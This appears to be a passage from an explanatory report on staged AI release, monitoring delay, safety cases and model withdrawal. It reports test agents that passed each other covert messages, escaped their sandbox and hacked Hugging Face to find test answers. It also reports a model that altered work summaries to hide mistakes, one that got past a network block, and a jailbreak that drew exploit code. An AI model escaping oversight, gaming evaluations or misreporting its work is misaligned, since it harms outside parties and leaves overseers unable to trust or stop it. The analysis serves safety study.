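| Published weights | What people report after changing the model | Anyone | Nothing about the copies people already have |

Each stage of a release adds people who were missing from the one before. Staff may use a model for thousands of hours, but few of them are lonely teenagers or fraudsters. Developers tend to choose their first outside customers because they trust them, so this group won't reveal much about attackers either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

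Limited access can also be brief. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) mentions a two-week gated rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A rollout that short can reveal a common fault, but not one that develops over months as a system builds up memories of its user.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can copy them and run the model without contacting the developer. The developer therefore cannot monitor how these copies are used or switch them off. It can take down its own download page or change the licence, but existing copies will keep working. It can also publish a corrected version, but people who want the old one, for instance because it refuses less, will keep it.

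Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model in 2023. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users can evaluate open models independently, which is an advantage for safety. A developer could keep some of the benefits of staged release by running a model on its own servers for several months and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turned up.

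### How delay adds up

Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000 each day, and a different person each time. One in 50 of these people complains, and the developer recognises the problem after ten complaints. On average, 500 people will have met the fault by then, however many users the model has. More people will meet it while the developer confirms the problem and withdraws the model:

total = 500 + (users / 10,000) × days needed to stop

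| Users | People affected each day | Time until the developer notices | Total if stopping takes a day | Total if stopping takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 500 days | 501 | 507 |
| 1 million | 100 | 5 days | 600 | 1,200 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 72 minutes | 10,500 | 70,500 |

Staging helps most when a developer is slow to react. Starting with a million users instead of 100 million spares 9,900 people if the developer can stop within a day, and 69,300 if it needs a week.

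The smallest group in the table would probably miss the fault, even though it looks safest. In a two-week trial with 10,000 users, about 14 people would encounter the fault, and there is a 75% chance that none of them would complain. If none did, the developer would move on to the next stage with false confidence.

Better monitoring helps the developer notice the fault sooner, but in a very large release, being able to stop quickly helps more. If a program catches half of the cases and the developer reacts to the tenth alert, only 20 people will have encountered the fault by then instead of 500. With 100 million users, though, this cuts the total only from 10,500 to 10,020 if stopping takes a day. Stopping within an hour, even without better monitoring, would cut it to about 920.

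These figures hold only if the early users resemble the later ones. A developer can help ensure this by choosing some of the early users at random instead of taking only volunteers. It also has to pause between stages. OpenAI hardly paused during the rollout of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which took about a day.

### The comparison with medicine

Drug regulators have much more experience of monitoring products after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and found later safety events for 71 (32%). The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the regulator's most serious label warning) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

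Nearly all the drugs stayed on sale with better warnings, so these events don't show that a third of the approvals were mistakes. Some dangers were bound to appear late. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the rule of three still allows a rate of one in 1,000. Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug, much as a developer's tests leave out many of its future users. Events were more common among drugs approved close to the regulator's deadline, which is consistent with the worry that hurried reviews miss more.

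The comparison with drugs is less useful for predicting how an AI failure would spread. People start a new drug at different times and react to it differently, so a rare side effect usually appears in scattered cases. A faulty update can reach every user of a chatbot on the same day, and a jailbreak that works for one person will often work for thousands of others. Some users also look for faults and share them, whereas patients rarely try to provoke a side effect.

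An AI developer can change a filter in hours, while a new drug warning has to reach doctors and change what they prescribe. But frequent model changes can also make slow harms harder to detect. A drug stays the same for years, so evidence about it accumulates. A developer that replaces its model every three months would do so about 17 times in the 4.2 years that a typical drug problem took to appear. It might never learn about a slow harm from one version, or might not know which version caused it.

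### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why testing before release suits drugs and cars, which mainly endanger their users, but is not enough for powerful AI. Before any customer saw a model, thieves could steal its weights, staff could secretly misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Some of these things could happen during training. METR compared developing such models to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strict security long before anyone makes a product.

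METR also considered which steps a developer can reverse. Taking a model offline ends its misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends the risk from staff. But stopping training doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, protect their weights better and disclose more about unreleased models. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary.

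Eighteen months later, models under test at OpenAI attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when the company was training research models it didn't intend to release. Agents in these training runs found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI hadn't enabled either. One team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team repaired it, but the people in charge of the response didn't know about the messages, and hacking evaluations resumed.

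The agents soon got out again. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the hacking test they were taking. They obtained a limited amount of private data and the passwords or keys to several of the company's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

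A capability test can be more dangerous than the product, and the way OpenAI ran this one made the attack more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents kept going when they should have given up. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards, as testers often do when they measure capabilities. It later repeated the test and found that using ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

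OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but not during this evaluation. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring, but it suggests that existing tools could have prevented much of the damage.

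OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model responsible and delayed its largest training runs. The incident also led California to sue the company in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim yet. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes other cases, including one in which a model in training altered summaries of its work to cover up mistakes.

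AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge during development. Internal testing and use therefore need some of the same precautions as a public release, including starting on a small scale and having a way to stop.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case requires the developer to explain why the results support the conclusion and what else has to be true for it to hold.

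For example, a safety case for letting a research model use tools might rest on three claims. The sandbox keeps the model off the internet. If the model gets out, a monitor detects it. If the monitor detects it, staff stop the run before the model does any damage.

Monitoring is of little use without a reliable way to stop a model, so claims about each should be checked separately. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got past a network block and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff shut it down only about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

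OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that can block further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a failure of Control Room also blocks all jobs, and that every research job involving agents must now have an approved safety case. The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the stop, and in September most of the delay came before the decision to intervene.

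In November, OpenAI set out its requirements for moving a model from research to public use. A model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage.

- In the research stage, OpenAI isn't yet sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models keep trying to break out so that it can find weaknesses.
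- In internal deployment, staff can connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reports. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's own behaviour, backed by real-time monitoring for leaks and attempts to get round security. It monitors all internal use that involves tools.
- In external deployment, customers give the model wider access, and OpenAI depends still more on the model's behaviour and on controls built into the product. It monitors most of this use, but not all of it.

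OpenAI also checks how easy a model is to monitor, which depends partly on how much of its planning appears in its written reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues would probably approve of the attention to training. They criticise earlier AI safety cases for focusing on the moment of release, when a developer may conclude that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision the company has already made.

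That could happen at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under the November rules, the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which leaves open how often it will. A better sign would be OpenAI rejecting a safety case and explaining which claim had failed.

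### Switching off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

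The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the suspension took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but others with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

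The company then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days when customers worldwide had no access to the models.

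The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it still controls the servers. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown, and De Mooy complains that the government published no criteria or timetable for its dealings with developers.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, which would favor a better filter over a shutdown. An agreed scale would also make it harder for a developer to play down a serious jailbreak in its own model.

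### What these measures can't fix

Developers never hear about some of the harm their models cause. A person who follows bad medical advice may blame the illness for what happens, and someone whose chatbot feeds a delusion may be pleased with the chatbot. If only one affected person in 5,000 complained in the rollout example, 50,000 people would have encountered the fault before the tenth complaint. Monitors can find some of these cases, but only if their designers know what to look for and the company is allowed to read the conversations. Users and independent researchers can also help, since they often see behaviour that a developer's own tests don't produce. Disclosure laws help mainly with serious incidents that a company already knows about.

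When developers find a problem after release, they usually have to respond before they can retrain the model. Vadlamani and colleagues note that fixes at this stage have to happen "on the fly". Developers therefore often start with a filter or new instructions, which may stop the visible symptom without fixing the cause.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt its users. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and so many people protested that it soon restored the older model for paying customers. Some of them had become attached to the agreeableness that worried critics. Businesses that build products on a model can lose money if it disappears suddenly, and the developer loses their fees and some of their trust. A company therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence before withdrawing a model, even as the number of people affected grows.

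Withdrawing a model does less harm if the developer keeps an older version ready. Anthropic's other models stayed available during the suspension, so customers could switch to them. Stopping before release does even less harm. When OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, no customers relied on it yet, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

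Some harms remain after a model is withdrawn. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but nobody can make a thief forget private data, take back instructions for a weapon or revive someone who has died. Stopping a release after it has reached 600 people would be a good result if the chatbot had flattered them about their business plans, but not if it had taught one of them how to make a dangerous virus. To prevent harms like that, developers still depend on tests done and safeguards put in place before anyone uses the model.
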